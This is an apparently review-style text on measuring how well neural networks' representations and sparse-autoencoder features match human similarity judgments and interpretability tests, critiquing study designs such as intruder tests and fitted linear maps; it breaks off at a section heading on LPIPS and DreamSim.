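| Pair | Rank for people | Rank for the model |
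|---|---|---|
| Lemon and banana | 1 | 2 |
| Ball and racket | 2 | 3 |
| Lemon and ball | 3 | 1 |
| Banana and ball | 4 | 4 |
| Banana and racket | 5 | 5 |
| Lemon and racket | 6 | 6 |

If *d* is the difference between a pair's two ranks and *m* is the number of pairs, Spearman's rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{m(m^2-1)} = 1-\frac{6(1+1+4)}{6(36-1)} \approx 0.83$$

This looks like a good match, even though the model treats the lemon as more like the ball than like the banana. The score is high partly because the model puts the three least similar pairs in the right order.

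### Scoring odd-one-out choices

For odd-one-out data, the researcher computes the three cosine similarities within each triplet, finds the most similar pair, and counts the remaining item as the model's choice. Muttenthaler and colleagues define accuracy as the share of triplets on which this choice matches the person's. Guessing gives 33%, and on THINGS a perfect model could reach only about 67%, because people disagree with one another.

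The four items above make four triplets. If people choose as their ratings suggest, they pick the ball as the odd one out of lemon, banana and ball, while the model picks the banana. Out of lemon, ball and racket, people pick the lemon and the model picks the racket. They agree on the other two triplets, so the model's accuracy is 50%. A single pair that the model treats as too similar can make it wrong on every triplet that contains that pair. The same numbers gave a correlation of 0.83, so scores from the two methods are hard to compare.

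### What changes when researchers fit a linear map first

Many studies adjust the embeddings before scoring them. The researcher replaces each embedding **x** with

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{W}\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{b}$$

and chooses the matrix **W** and the vector **b** to make the human answers in a training set as probable as possible. In the example, a map that shrinks the direction for "yellow and round" would make the lemon and the ball less similar, which could correct both errors. The researcher then scores the adjusted model on answers that played no part in the fitting.

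This score measures how well a linear map can extract human similarities from the model's embeddings, rather than how similar the embeddings themselves are. The map can be very flexible. For embeddings with 1,152 entries, **W** contains about 1.3 million adjustable numbers.

In 2017, Peterson and colleagues showed how well a far simpler map could predict human ratings. The map only gave each entry of the embedding its own weight. The table shows the share of variance in those ratings that their best network explained for four of their six image sets.

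| Images | Human reliability | No fitting | Fitted, new images | Fitted, new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Mixed | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Furniture | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| Fruits | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.53 |

In the "new pairs" column, each test image could also appear in other pairs used for fitting. Two of these scores are slightly above the human reliability, which suggests that the test was too easy. With entirely new images, the improvement for furniture fell from 48 percentage points to 16. The weights also worked poorly on other kinds of object. Weights fitted to animals explained 2% of the variance for furniture, compared with 19% for the network without fitting.

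In a second experiment, Peterson and colleagues divided new images into two, three or four groups, using either the fitted or the original similarities, and had people learn the groups by trial and error. People learned the groups based on the fitted similarities more easily. This is better evidence that the fitting had captured something about people than a match between two sets of similarity values, because the learners never rated anything.

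Fitting a model to human similarity judgments can also damage it without lowering its score. Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted a full matrix to human choices from the THINGS dataset, then checked the nearest neighbour of each of 50,000 photographs. Only 12.2% of the photographs kept the neighbour they had before fitting. When the researchers added a penalty for disturbing local structure, 76.3% kept it, and human alignment was only marginally worse. So two versions of one model can match people almost equally well even though one has lost most of its fine distinctions. The version fitted without the penalty was also worse than the original model at learning new categories from a few examples.

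### Coarse and fine judgments

*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (*Nature*, November 2025) separates broad distinctions from fine ones. Lampinen and Greff (2025) give an example of the problem that motivated it in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*. Asked to pick the odd one out from a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people choose the starfish, but most vision models choose the cat because they rely more on superficial attributes such as background colour and texture.

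The researchers began with SigLIP, a network trained to match photographs with text. Its choice of the odd one out matched people's on 44.2% of THINGS triplets, and on 61.7% after the researchers fitted a linear map. They then used the fitted network to pick the odd one out in 10 million triplets of other photographs, and trained several other networks to reproduce its choices.

A new dataset called Levels, collected to test the results, contains judgments from 473 people, with five answers for each triplet. Coarse triplets show images from three different categories, fine triplets show three images from one category, and class-boundary triplets show two images from one category and one from another. Class-boundary triplets mostly test whether a model can tell categories apart.

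| Triplets | Agreement between people | Networks before the extra training | Networks after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 61.9% | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% |
| Fine | 65.9% | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% |
| Class boundary | 89.2% | 70.4–93.7% | Up to 93.2% |

Before the extra training, one standard classifier was barely better than guessing on coarse triplets, although such networks did very well on class-boundary triplets. A network can evidently learn to tell a thousand categories apart without learning which of them people find similar. The human agreement figure measures only how often one person matches the majority of the other four, so the networks that scored above it did not necessarily exceed a true ceiling.

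The networks were trained on imitated human answers, so their higher scores on similar questions are unsurprising and less informative than their other results. After this training, the networks' uncertainty on coarse triplets correlated with people's response times at about 0.5, up from at most 0.18. The networks also improved in 32 of 40 tests of learning categories from a single example of each. Before this training, one network placed lizards near some plants and fruits with similar textures, colours or backgrounds. Afterwards, it placed them close to other animals, so a photograph of a lizard became a more useful example of "animal". This is evidence that the network had acquired something like the broad human category, at least for generalizing from examples.

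The gains on fine triplets were smaller, as one would expect from training that started with random THINGS triplets.

The researchers also tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two general-purpose Google models that handle both text and images. On Levels, they matched or slightly beat the better vision networks that lacked the extra training, but scored well below the networks that had it. Learning from language evidently wasn't enough to close the gap. Both models are now old, so their results are a poor guide to how current models would score.

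### Can the best score identify the right model?

In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) tested whether researchers can find the model that represents things most as people do by comparing models' scores after fitting. They simulated experiments in which they knew the right answer.

They fitted each of 20 vision networks to 4.5 million THINGS choices with a full matrix and adjusted the randomness of each network's answers so that they were as inconsistent as people's. Then they used one network to answer triplets in place of the human participants, fitted all 20 networks to these simulated answers from scratch, and checked which one predicted new answers best. If the method works, the best predictor should be the network that produced the answers. They ran 600 such simulations for each amount of data.

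The method picked the right winner less than 20% of the time with a few thousand triplets, less than half the time with about 100,000, and less than 80% of the time even with 4.2 million, nearly as many as THINGS contains. Picking at random would be right 5% of the time.

The errors were systematic. One version of CLIP, another network trained on images and text, often matched the answers best even when a different network had produced them. The networks that the fitting had changed most were among the hardest to identify. Avitan and Golan also reduced every network to 500 dimensions so that each had the same number of adjustable weights, but this didn't help. When they added ten more networks, the success rate fell to about 70%. Even the easier task of identifying whether the source had learned from labels, from images alone or from images with text had a success rate of only 73.7%.

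A less flexible map made the right network easier to identify but made the networks worse at predicting real human choices. With the most flexible map, a full matrix, several networks came close to the noise ceiling on the human data, and none was significantly better than the rest. A researcher who judged methods only by predictive accuracy would choose the full matrix, even though it is the worst map for telling the networks apart.

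The exact rates depend on which networks are compared. But the simulated task was easier than a real study in one respect, because the network that produced the answers was always among the candidates. In a real study people produce the answers, so the source is never among the candidate models. The problem matters a great deal to someone who wants to infer how people represent objects, or whether a model represents them the same way, but not to someone who only wants to predict human choices. Avitan and Golan suggest choosing triplets on which the candidate models disagree, much as Guo and colleagues did with faces.

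Re Depaolini and Hasson found a similar problem with ratings of how authentic AI-generated images look. Several networks predicted the ratings about equally well, but heatmaps of the image regions that most affected their predictions generally agreed only weakly between different types of network. Some of the successful networks also relied mainly on image quality, which is related to authenticity but isn't the same thing.

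### Different attributes, same table

A match in representational similarity analysis doesn't show that a model has human-like concepts, because different sets of features can produce exactly the same table of similarities. This is true even when researchers haven't fitted a map from the model to the human judgments. For example, a model with one unit for animals and another for red things can produce the same table as a model with two units that each mix these attributes.

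| Item | Model 1: animal | Model 1: red | Model 2: first unit | Model 2: second unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red bird | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Grey bird | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Red car | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1.41 |
| Grey car | −1 | −1 | −1.41 | 0 |

Both models give the red bird and the grey bird a cosine similarity of 0, and the red bird and the grey car a similarity of −1. The other pairs match too, so the two tables correlate perfectly. But neither unit in the second model separates birds from cars. In general, if the rows of **X** are the embeddings and **Q** is any rotation, then

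$$(\mathbf{X}\mathbf{Q})(\mathbf{X}\mathbf{Q})^{\top}=\mathbf{X}\mathbf{X}^{\top}$$

The second model still contains the information about animals, since adding its two units separates the birds from the cars. But researchers who study features want to know which directions the model uses, and the table can't show that.

The choice of items creates a more serious ambiguity. Suppose every animal in a set of photographs stands on grass and every tool lies on a workbench. A model that represents only the background will group the animals together and the tools together, and so will people who are thinking about what the objects are. More photographs of the same kind would not show whether the model represents the objects or only the backgrounds, but a few photographs of tools on grass would.

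### How superposition distorts the comparison

Two networks with the same features can also produce very different similarity tables, so a mismatch between tables doesn't show that the features differ. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. For example, two units can represent three features with directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. An item with only the first feature and an item with only the second then have a cosine similarity of −0.5. If another network puts the same three features at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, the similarity of those two items is 0.5.

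Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, worked out the size of this effect. If **z** lists an item's feature values and the matrix **A** packs them into the units, the item's embedding is **Az**. The dot product of the embeddings of items *i* and *j* is then

$$\mathbf{z}_i^{\top}\mathbf{G}\,\mathbf{z}_j,\qquad \mathbf{G}=\mathbf{A}^{\top}\mathbf{A}$$

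where **G** records how much each feature's direction overlaps with every other. For two networks with the same features and many items, the correlation between their tables is approximately

$$\rho\approx\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\mathbf{G}_a\mathbf{G}_b)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(\mathbf{G}_a^2)\,\mathrm{Tr}(\mathbf{G}_b^2)}}$$

Here Tr is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. The feature values no longer appear in the formula, so the score depends only on how the two networks pack their features. If each packs *n* features into *m* units at random, the expected score is roughly *m*/(*m*+*n*). Two networks that pack the same 1,000 features into 100 units at random would score only about 0.09.

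Liu and colleagues found in simulations that superposition can reverse a ranking. Two networks that shared only some of their features sometimes scored higher than two that shared all of them, because the second pair packed its features more tightly.

The same formula gives a rough estimate for comparisons with people. If human similarity judgments reflected the same 1,000 features, all equally important and with no overlap, **G** for people would be the identity matrix. The expected score would then be about √(*m*/(*m*+*n*)), or 0.30 with 100 units, so a model with exactly the human features would look like a poor match.

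These figures apply when the features are uncorrelated and each network packs them independently. Real networks that learn from similar data may pack features in similar ways, which would reduce the distortion. Liu and colleagues also tested real vision networks, using SAEs to separate the features. In most comparisons, one network's SAE features predicted the other network's activations better than the first network's raw activations did. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) had found much the same in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, using other measures that match or predict individual units. In their small artificial networks, replacing the units with SAE features improved the match when the networks had 16 or 32 units but worsened it when they had 8, perhaps because the 8-unit networks shared fewer features. Both studies compared networks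 with each other, so they don't show that SAEs would improve a match with human judgments.

### Matching individual neurons and features

Two studies of language models tried to find which parts of the representation produce the match with human similarity. Fedzechkina and colleagues, in work now called ExpertLens, looked for the neurons that detect each concept. For "cat", they collected 400 generated sentences about cats and 1,000 about other things, and tested how well each neuron's activation separated the two sets. They counted neurons that passed a threshold as experts on cats. They then measured the similarity of two concepts as the number of neurons that are experts on both, divided by the number that are experts on at least one.

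The overlap between words' expert neurons correlated with the human scores for 1,000 word pairs from MEN at 0.70 in a model with 70 million parameters and 0.79 in one with 12 billion. Cosine similarities between the models' embeddings of single words never correlated above 0.25. Fedzechkina and colleagues conclude that expert neurons capture human similarity much better than embeddings do.

That comparison is uneven, though, because each set of experts draws on hundreds of sentences, while each embedding comes from one isolated word. A fairer test would average each concept's embeddings over the same 400 sentences. The sentences may also create some of the overlap between sets of experts. Sentences about coffee often mention cups, so a neuron that detects cups could qualify as an expert on both coffee and cups. This would raise the correlation with MEN, whose scores measure relatedness.

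Fedzechkina and colleagues' test of categories is harder to explain away. Of the neurons that were experts on all four of "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cheetah", 42% were also experts on "animal". When the researchers paired "animal" with four concepts from another category, such as items of clothing, the figure averaged about 8%. The other nine categories showed the same pattern. But the researchers didn't activate or suppress any of these neurons, so the study doesn't show whether the model uses them to treat a dog as an animal.

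Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, asked whether SAE features match human categories better than ordinary embeddings do. They used lists of members of categories such as birds, where people had rated how typical each member is (a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin). They put each word into the sentence "This is a …", recorded which SAE features were active on it, and measured the similarity between two words by the overlap in their sets of active features.

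When Bolik and colleagues grouped the words by this overlap, the groups matched the human categories no better than groups based on the model's ordinary activations. The best SAE result was often below the best result from embeddings. Within most categories, the correlation between typicality and a member's overlap with its category name was close to zero. Embeddings also failed to reproduce typicality, so the SAE had not lost an existing match. The SAE rankings agreed more closely with the model's cosine similarities than with people's ratings. The main results come from a model with 270 million parameters, but they report broadly similar trends in models of up to 27 billion.

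The overlap measure may explain part of this failure. It counts every active feature equally, so a feature for a word's spelling matters as much as one for having wings. Watanabe's theorem shows why equal counting is a bad way to measure similarity, and weighting the features might work better.

In a second experiment, Bolik and colleagues added up to five adjectives to each noun in 200 phrases. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so adding "yellow" should leave the features for "shovel" active and perhaps add one for the colour. But typically 20–60% of the features active on the noun alone switched off, and more did so with each added adjective. In the middle layers, about 60% of these features had been active at an earlier layer for the same phrase. The model may therefore have already used some of them, but a comparison of active features at a single layer would count them as missing.

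## What do people's judgments show about single features?

To test a single feature, researchers give people a task that is easy only if the inputs that activate the feature seem to belong together, because comparing tables of similarities can't test one feature alone. People can look for anything the inputs have in common, so even the feature for coins, banknotes and cheques could score well.

A person's success also depends on which examples the researcher chose and what the person must distinguish them from. Changing either can alter the results sharply.

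### Word intrusion

The design comes from research on topic models, programs that find groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) tested the common assumption that these groups mean something to people. They took the five most probable words in a topic and added an intruder, a word that was improbable in that topic but probable in another, so that people couldn't reject it just for being rare. Eight online workers tried to pick out the word that didn't belong. Most people can find "apple" among dog, cat, horse, pig and cow, but they have to guess when the words are car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue and Zaire. A topic's score is the share of workers who find the intruder, which would be about 17% if they all guessed.

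One high-scoring topic consisted of artist, exhibition, gallery, museum and painting. These words are related, but an artist is not similar to a gallery. Across all topics, the scores correlated only weakly with a dictionary-based measure of word similarity (ρ = 0.11). People doing this task seem to look for any connection between the words, not just the narrow kind of similarity that SimLex-999 measures.

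Another topic contained committee, legislation, proposal, republican and taxis. Seven of the eight workers picked "taxis" as the intruder, but they were wrong, because the model had put that word in the topic. The topic therefore scored close to zero, although measuring only the workers' agreement would have made it look like one of the best.

Chang and colleagues compared three kinds of topic model on newspaper and encyclopedia articles. The correlated topic model usually predicted unseen documents best but got the lowest scores from people. This may be partly because it finds topics that are related to each other, so the intruder for one topic could come from a close neighbour and be harder to spot.

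*Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* names intrusion and direct rating (usually on a three-point scale) as the two human measures of topic quality. *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (2026) adds a test of whether topics are distinct, in which people judge whether a list of words comes from one topic or mixes two. Word intrusion doesn't measure distinctness, so a model with 50 near-copies of one good topic could still get a high intrusion score.

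### The forced-choice feature test

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, 2020) used a related task to compare two ways of showing people what a feature in an image network responds to. People saw either synthetic pictures, which a program had adjusted to activate the feature as strongly as possible, or photographs that activated it strongly. They then chose which of two new photographs also activated the feature. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic pictures and more often with photographs, compared with 50% for guessing.

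*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) extended the test to 767 units in nine networks, with more than 1,900 participants. In each trial, people saw nine images that activated the unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly. When the examples were photographs, accuracy was about 80% for all the networks. Larger networks and more training data made no practical difference. Networks whose decisions resembled people's weren't easier to interpret either.

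These scores come from the easiest version of the task, in which one of the two new photographs was among the most activating in a large collection and the other was among the least. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the task for two networks with slightly less extreme photographs, starting at the 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy dropped sharply, and with synthetic examples it fell almost to chance. Units that had been easy often became hard.

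They considered whether the harder version was unfair because a unit might respond to one thing when it is most active and to something else when it is less active. They found no separate cluster of extreme activations, which they took as evidence against this. But a smooth distribution of activations doesn't rule it out. The "Golden Gate Bridge" feature, for example, also fires weakly on other monuments, and there need not be a gap between its weak and strong activations. Either way, 80% accuracy on the easy version is a poor guide to how well people could predict the unit's response to an ordinary photograph.

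The test is also expensive. Testing the roughly 7,000 units of one old network would cost about $25,000. Zimmermann and other researchers later developed an automatic substitute, the Machine Interpretability Score.

### Paulo and Belrose's intruder test

Paulo and Belrose adapted word intrusion to SAEs by using short passages instead of single words, because many features are active on more than one word in a passage. They trained SAEs on four layers of SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters. In each trial, the four genuine passages activated the feature at about the same strength, and the intruder activated other features but not this one. They highlighted the tokens on which the feature was active in the genuine passages, and a similar number of random tokens in the intruder.

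Paulo and Belrose did the human part of the task themselves. Their accuracy averaged 65% over 56 features, where guessing would give 20%, and it was 78% on passages from the strongest activations. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. This supports their view that people can recognize what a feature responds to without a written explanation, though a rater may silently put the meaning into words. It is less clear how well other people would do, since someone who works on SAEs knows to look for odd patterns in spelling or punctuation.

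The correlation of 0.87 between two raters is higher than one would expect from 40 features with only three to five trials each. If a rater's true accuracy on a feature is 65%, the score from four trials has a standard error of about 24 percentage points. If the raters had seen different trials, this noise would probably have pushed the correlation well below 0.87. They may have judged the same passages, in which case an unusually easy intruder would have raised both their scores. The correlation would then show that two specialists judged the same passages similarly, but not that a feature would get the same score on new passages.

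Paulo and Belrose also gave the task to language models. The scores from Claude Sonnet 3.5, a model from 2024, correlated with the human scores at 0.84 over the 56 features. In the smaller set, its correlations with the two raters were 0.86 and 0.69. The features were generally harder for the model than for the human rater.

A method that needed less compute did much worse. Paulo and Belrose used a small model to turn each passage into an embedding, then checked whether passages that activated a feature were closer to one another than to passages that didn't. The resulting scores had a correlation of only 0.48 with the human scores. They suspect that the embeddings reflect the whole passage, while the feature may depend on only one or two tokens. If so, the overall similarity of two passages is weak evidence of whether they share a feature.

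In a final variation, all five passages activated the same feature and the intruder differed only in strength. This task should be impossible if the feature means the same thing at every strength. The language model Llama 3.1 70B found a weak intruder among strong passages 51% of the time, so for many features the weaker passages must differ in some noticeable way. It found a strong intruder among weak passages only 13% of the time, which is below the 20% expected from guessing. People didn't do this version, so we don't know whether they would notice the same differences.

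### Answering by elimination

In May 2026, Colin and colleagues showed that people can score above chance on the forced-choice feature test without understanding the feature. They kept the nine weakly activating images but replaced the nine strongly activating ones with images from the middle of the activation range, which carry almost no information about the feature. Accuracy should have fallen to 50%, but it was 60.0% for ResNet-50 (62 participants) and 53.6% for ViT-B/32 (46 participants), both significantly above chance.

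The weakly activating images had revealed part of the answer. If they all show corn and one of the two new photographs does too, the other photograph is probably the right choice. A person can work this out without knowing what the unit responds to.

Zimmermann and colleagues had scored ResNet-50 at 83% and ViT-B/32 at 80%. Subtracting the new baselines reverses their order, leaving 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 26 for ViT-B/32. But the two are practically tied if each gain is divided by the room left above the baseline, as in Cohen's kappa, which gives 23/40, or 57.5%, for ResNet-50 and 26.4/46.4, or 56.9%, for ViT-B/32. Because the order depends on the method of correction, the control experiment gives more reason to doubt that a three-point difference between networks matters than to conclude that ViT-B/32 is more interpretable.

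Nobody seems to have run a similar control on the intruder test, which may also have a shortcut. A real feature often highlights tokens of one kind, such as nouns, while random highlighting may fall on "of" or half a word. A rater could therefore pick the passage with the strangest highlighting and ignore what the other passages have in common. Researchers could check this by taking the four genuine passages from four different features, each with its real highlighting, and adding one passage with random highlighting. Accuracy above 20%, the rate expected from guessing among five passages, would suggest that raters can find the intruder from the highlighting alone.

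### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues replaced the forced choice with two tasks that have no wrong option to eliminate. In both, people see a synthetic picture that activates a feature, nine photographs that activate it strongly, and heatmaps of where it fires in each photograph. In the pointing task, they click where they expect the feature to fire in a new photograph. In the describing task, they write a short description of the feature and rate their confidence from 1 to 5.

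The pointing score compares the click with a heatmap of the new photograph. Let *p* be the share of pixels that are less active than the clicked one, and *p*ₘ the share that are less active than average. The score is

$$s=\begin{cases}0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_m} & \text{if } p<p_m\\[2ex] 0.5+0.5\,\dfrac{p-p_m}{1-p_m} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A click on a pixel of average activity scores 0.5, which Colin and colleagues treat as chance. If 80% of the pixels are below average, a click on a pixel more active than 95% of all pixels scores 0.875. But random clicks would average 0.75 − 0.5*p*ₘ, where *p*ₘ is the share of pixels below average. That is 0.35 in this example, and it equals 0.5 only if half the pixels are below average. A score of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean quite the same thing for a feature that fires in one small spot as for one that fires across the image.

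The descriptions have two scores. Plausibility is the average cosine similarity, computed with the image-and-text network CLIP, between the description and the parts of the photographs where the feature fires most. Descriptions paired with the wrong feature would score about 0.19. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature.

The researchers trained an SAE on each of six networks and tested 500 to 1,300 features from each, using 13,400 responses from 377 people. Two of the networks learned from labeled photographs. The other four are general-purpose foundation models, which learn from images alone or from images with text.

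| Network | Learned from | Pointing (%) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (smaller) | Labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Images and text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Images and text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

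All four foundation models scored lower on pointing, plausibility and agreement than ViT-B, a network of the same size trained with labels. People were most confident about the features of DINOv2, which had the lowest scores for pointing and agreement, so confidence is evidently not a good substitute for testing.

ViT-B's lead in pointing is less certain than it looks in the table. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks against heatmaps from a second method, ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S fell below both DINOv3 and CLIP. The choice of features may also have helped the labeled networks, because the researchers tested the features that mattered most for sorting photographs into categories, which is close to what those networks had learned to do. These features probably often respond to the main object, so a person who ignored the hints and clicked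 on the object might score well. Colin and colleagues report no control for this like the one they ran on the forced-choice test.

### Coarse alignment and interpretable features

Colin and colleagues then checked whether networks that match human similarity judgments also have features that people can interpret. Such a link would connect the two main uses of these judgments. They ranked the six networks by human alignment and by each interpretability score, and correlated the rankings.

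| Human judgments | Kind of similarity | Pointing | Plausibility | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| THINGS | Coarse | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Levels | Coarse | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Levels | Fine | 0.20 | 0.26 | −0.06 |
| NIGHTS | Fine | −0.41 | −0.47 | −0.33 |

The networks that grouped objects into broad categories as people do tended to have more interpretable features. Matching people on fine visual differences didn't help. The first result is plausible, since a feature that follows a familiar category should be easier to recognize and name.

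But a correlation across six networks is very imprecise. The 95% intervals for the pointing results overlap, running from roughly 0.1 to 0.98 on THINGS and −0.9 to 0.6 on NIGHTS. Colin and colleagues report *p* = 0.036 for the THINGS correlation, but 0.84 is borderline, because in the standard exact test for six items without ties, a rank correlation must reach 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level.

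They calculated 33 correlations in total, across similarity judgments, task performance and properties of the heatmaps. Seven are significant at the 5% level, and one or two would be expected by chance. The three results for THINGS aren't independent confirmations, because the three interpretability scores correlate strongly with one another. On Levels, the coarse correlations were also positive, but none was significant. If the networks barely differed in fine alignment, as Colin and colleagues suggest, any correlation with it would be hard to detect.

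The strongest correlation was with locality, the degree to which a feature fires in one small part of an image (0.91 for pointing). Locality and coarse alignment may also be correlated with each other, and six networks aren't enough to separate them. Zimmermann and colleagues had found no reliable relation between concentrated activation and forced-choice accuracy among individual units. Their units were not SAE features and their task was different, so the two results don't strictly conflict. The coarse-alignment finding is a good hypothesis to test on many more networks, preferably with the analysis fixed in advance.

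### When a network calls two patches similar

Researchers can compare human and network similarity directly in prototype networks. To classify a photograph of a bird, such a network compares regions of it with prototypes, which are patches from earlier photographs, and uses the matches to choose a species. The explanation for its decision is that part of the bird looks like a particular patch, which helps only if people see the likeness too. *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of these networks, describes a case in which a network called ProtoTree gave similarity scores of 0.96 to 0.99 to matches that may look quite dissimilar to a person.

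In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) had people rate how similar the matched patches looked. For ProtoTree, the ratings correlated with the network's own scores at 0.06. For ProtoPNet, another network, two studies gave correlations of −0.25 and −0.52, neither significant. The reported *p*-values imply that each ProtoPNet figure comes from only about ten data points, too few to establish even the direction of the relation. The ProtoTree result is harder to dismiss, although a correlation would also be low if most of the rated matches had nearly the same score.

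People in the same project tended to accept whatever explanation they saw. They judged 54% of ProtoPNet's wrong classifications to be correct, and 63% of ProtoTree's. Presenting two patches as a match may therefore make them look more alike and inflate similarity ratings.

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, objected that people may not agree on what each point of a rating scale means. They also thought the rectangles marking the patches were misleading, because a rectangle could include areas the network had not used. So they outlined the active area itself and asked for choices instead of ratings. People saw two pairs of patches and said which was conceptually closer, or chose "Both" or "None". The study covered seven methods and photographs of birds, cars, cats and dogs.

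People accepted only 31–43% of the matches as similar, depending on the method. In a separate test with the same four options, they accepted 52–95% of the prototypes themselves as showing a relevant part of the subject. For the best method, the figures were 43% and 95%. The answer format therefore can't be the main reason the similarity figures were low. People usually recognized what the stored patch showed, but often didn't see the same thing in the region the network had matched to it. However, participants first had to answer seven practice questions exactly as the researchers expected, which may have selected people who shared the researchers' idea of similarity.

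Davoodi and colleagues also showed people ProtoPNet's ten strongest matches for a photograph, each labeled with a number for its species, and asked which species the network had chosen. They were right 96% of the time, although people had accepted only 40% of the same network's matches as similar. They could evidently predict the decision by checking which number appeared most often and had the highest confidence, without seeing why any patch matched. People's success at predicting a network's decisions is therefore weak evidence that its concepts make sense to them.

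Later studies returned to asking about one concept at a time. In *DisParQ* (2026), 120 people saw patches for one prototype and chose which of four marked regions in a new image showed the same concept, or "None of the above". They also rated how consistent the patches were. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) had 54 people judge whether a prototype's patches show a single concept or should be split into two.

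### How examples and distractors set the difficulty

Suppose four passages mention coffee and the intruder is about tax law. A person will find the intruder whether they think the feature responds to coffee, hot drinks or breakfast. If the intruder is about tea, only the coffee explanation rules it out. Paulo and Belrose drew their intruders from passages that activated other features, so most were probably as easy to spot as the one about tax law. High accuracy therefore shows that people found something the examples have in common, but the feature may respond to something else.

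The feature that responds to "coff" would do very well on such a trial. But if three passages mentioned coffee, one mentioned coffins and the intruder was about tea, most people would probably pick the coffin passage, even though it activates the feature. Distractors may also change which attributes people notice, as "sunbeam" did for "sunrise" and "sunset".

Intruders that are harder to spot aren't always better, though. SAE features sometimes fail to activate on a passage that seems to fit them, and if that passage becomes the intruder, even someone who understands the feature will get the trial wrong. Researchers could use both near and distant intruders and report the scores separately. The difference would show how precisely people understood the feature.

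The choice of activating examples also matters. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue that if you collect every image above an activation threshold, many will be only just above it, so a small change in the threshold can replace many examples and change what the feature seems to mean. They show mathematically that this can happen, but in their simulation a small increase in the threshold removed only about 2–3% of the examples, so the problem may often be mild.

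Researchers must also decide what counts as a pass. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which applies the intruder test to a model of protein structure, calls a feature interpretable if accuracy is at least 50%. If accuracy only had to be significantly above the 20% expected from guessing, 61 of its 141 features would pass, but a feature could pass even if most answers were wrong.

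Testing each feature carefully leaves time for very few. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), participants worked out what a feature responded to and then predicted its activation on other images. The study began with 21 people and covered only two features, one for bare branches and one for water, because those two alone took 25 minutes on average. Its results are weak evidence about the thousands of other features in an SAE. In a pilot study, Colin and colleagues found that testing more features improved their estimate for a whole network more than repeating trials on the same features.

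### Interpretable examples and the feature's role

All these tests start from inputs that activate a feature, so they can miss inputs that should activate it but don't. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) notes that larger SAEs have more interpretable features but also more problems such as feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate on an input because a more specific one activates instead. The feature for words beginning with "sta" that didn't activate on "state" looks like an example of absorption.

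An interpretable feature may also be an accident of one SAE's training run. Colin and colleagues trained a second SAE on each network from a different random start, and counted a feature as stable if its cosine similarity to some feature in the second SAE was above 0.5. Only about half the features for CLIP and DINOv3 were stable. Yet people could locate the unstable features about as well as the stable ones. Leaving out the unstable features changed no network's pointing score by more than 3.3 points, and it lowered CLIP's score.

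The examples also don't show what the feature does to the model's output. Paulo and Belrose acknowledge that explanations scored by how well they predict activations may miss a feature's causal effects. If people or language models could predict when features fire, replacing the real activations with predicted ones while the model runs should reduce its performance only slightly. Paulo and Belrose tried this in earlier work, with mostly negative results.

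*From Input to Output* describes what activates a feature, what the feature changes in the output, and how the two fit together. Its two raters agreed well even after correction for chance (κ = 0.83), but they rated how plausible the descriptions were, and a plausible description can be wrong.

A stricter test would have people predict how a feature affects what the model writes. They could read four passages that activate the feature, then choose which of two continuations the model wrote while researchers artificially strengthened that feature. If the feature responds to coffee but makes the model write about mornings, people who understood only the examples would choose the wrong continuation.

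## Can automatic measures stand in for human judges?

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, estimate that having people test every unit in 835 image networks would cost more than a billion dollars. They instead use a formula to choose the answers in the forced-choice feature test. Other researchers average the similarities among a feature's examples or use a language model in place of human judges. Any of these measures can match human results overall and still be a poor substitute, for instance if it gets right the trials that people get wrong.

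### LPIPS and DreamSim

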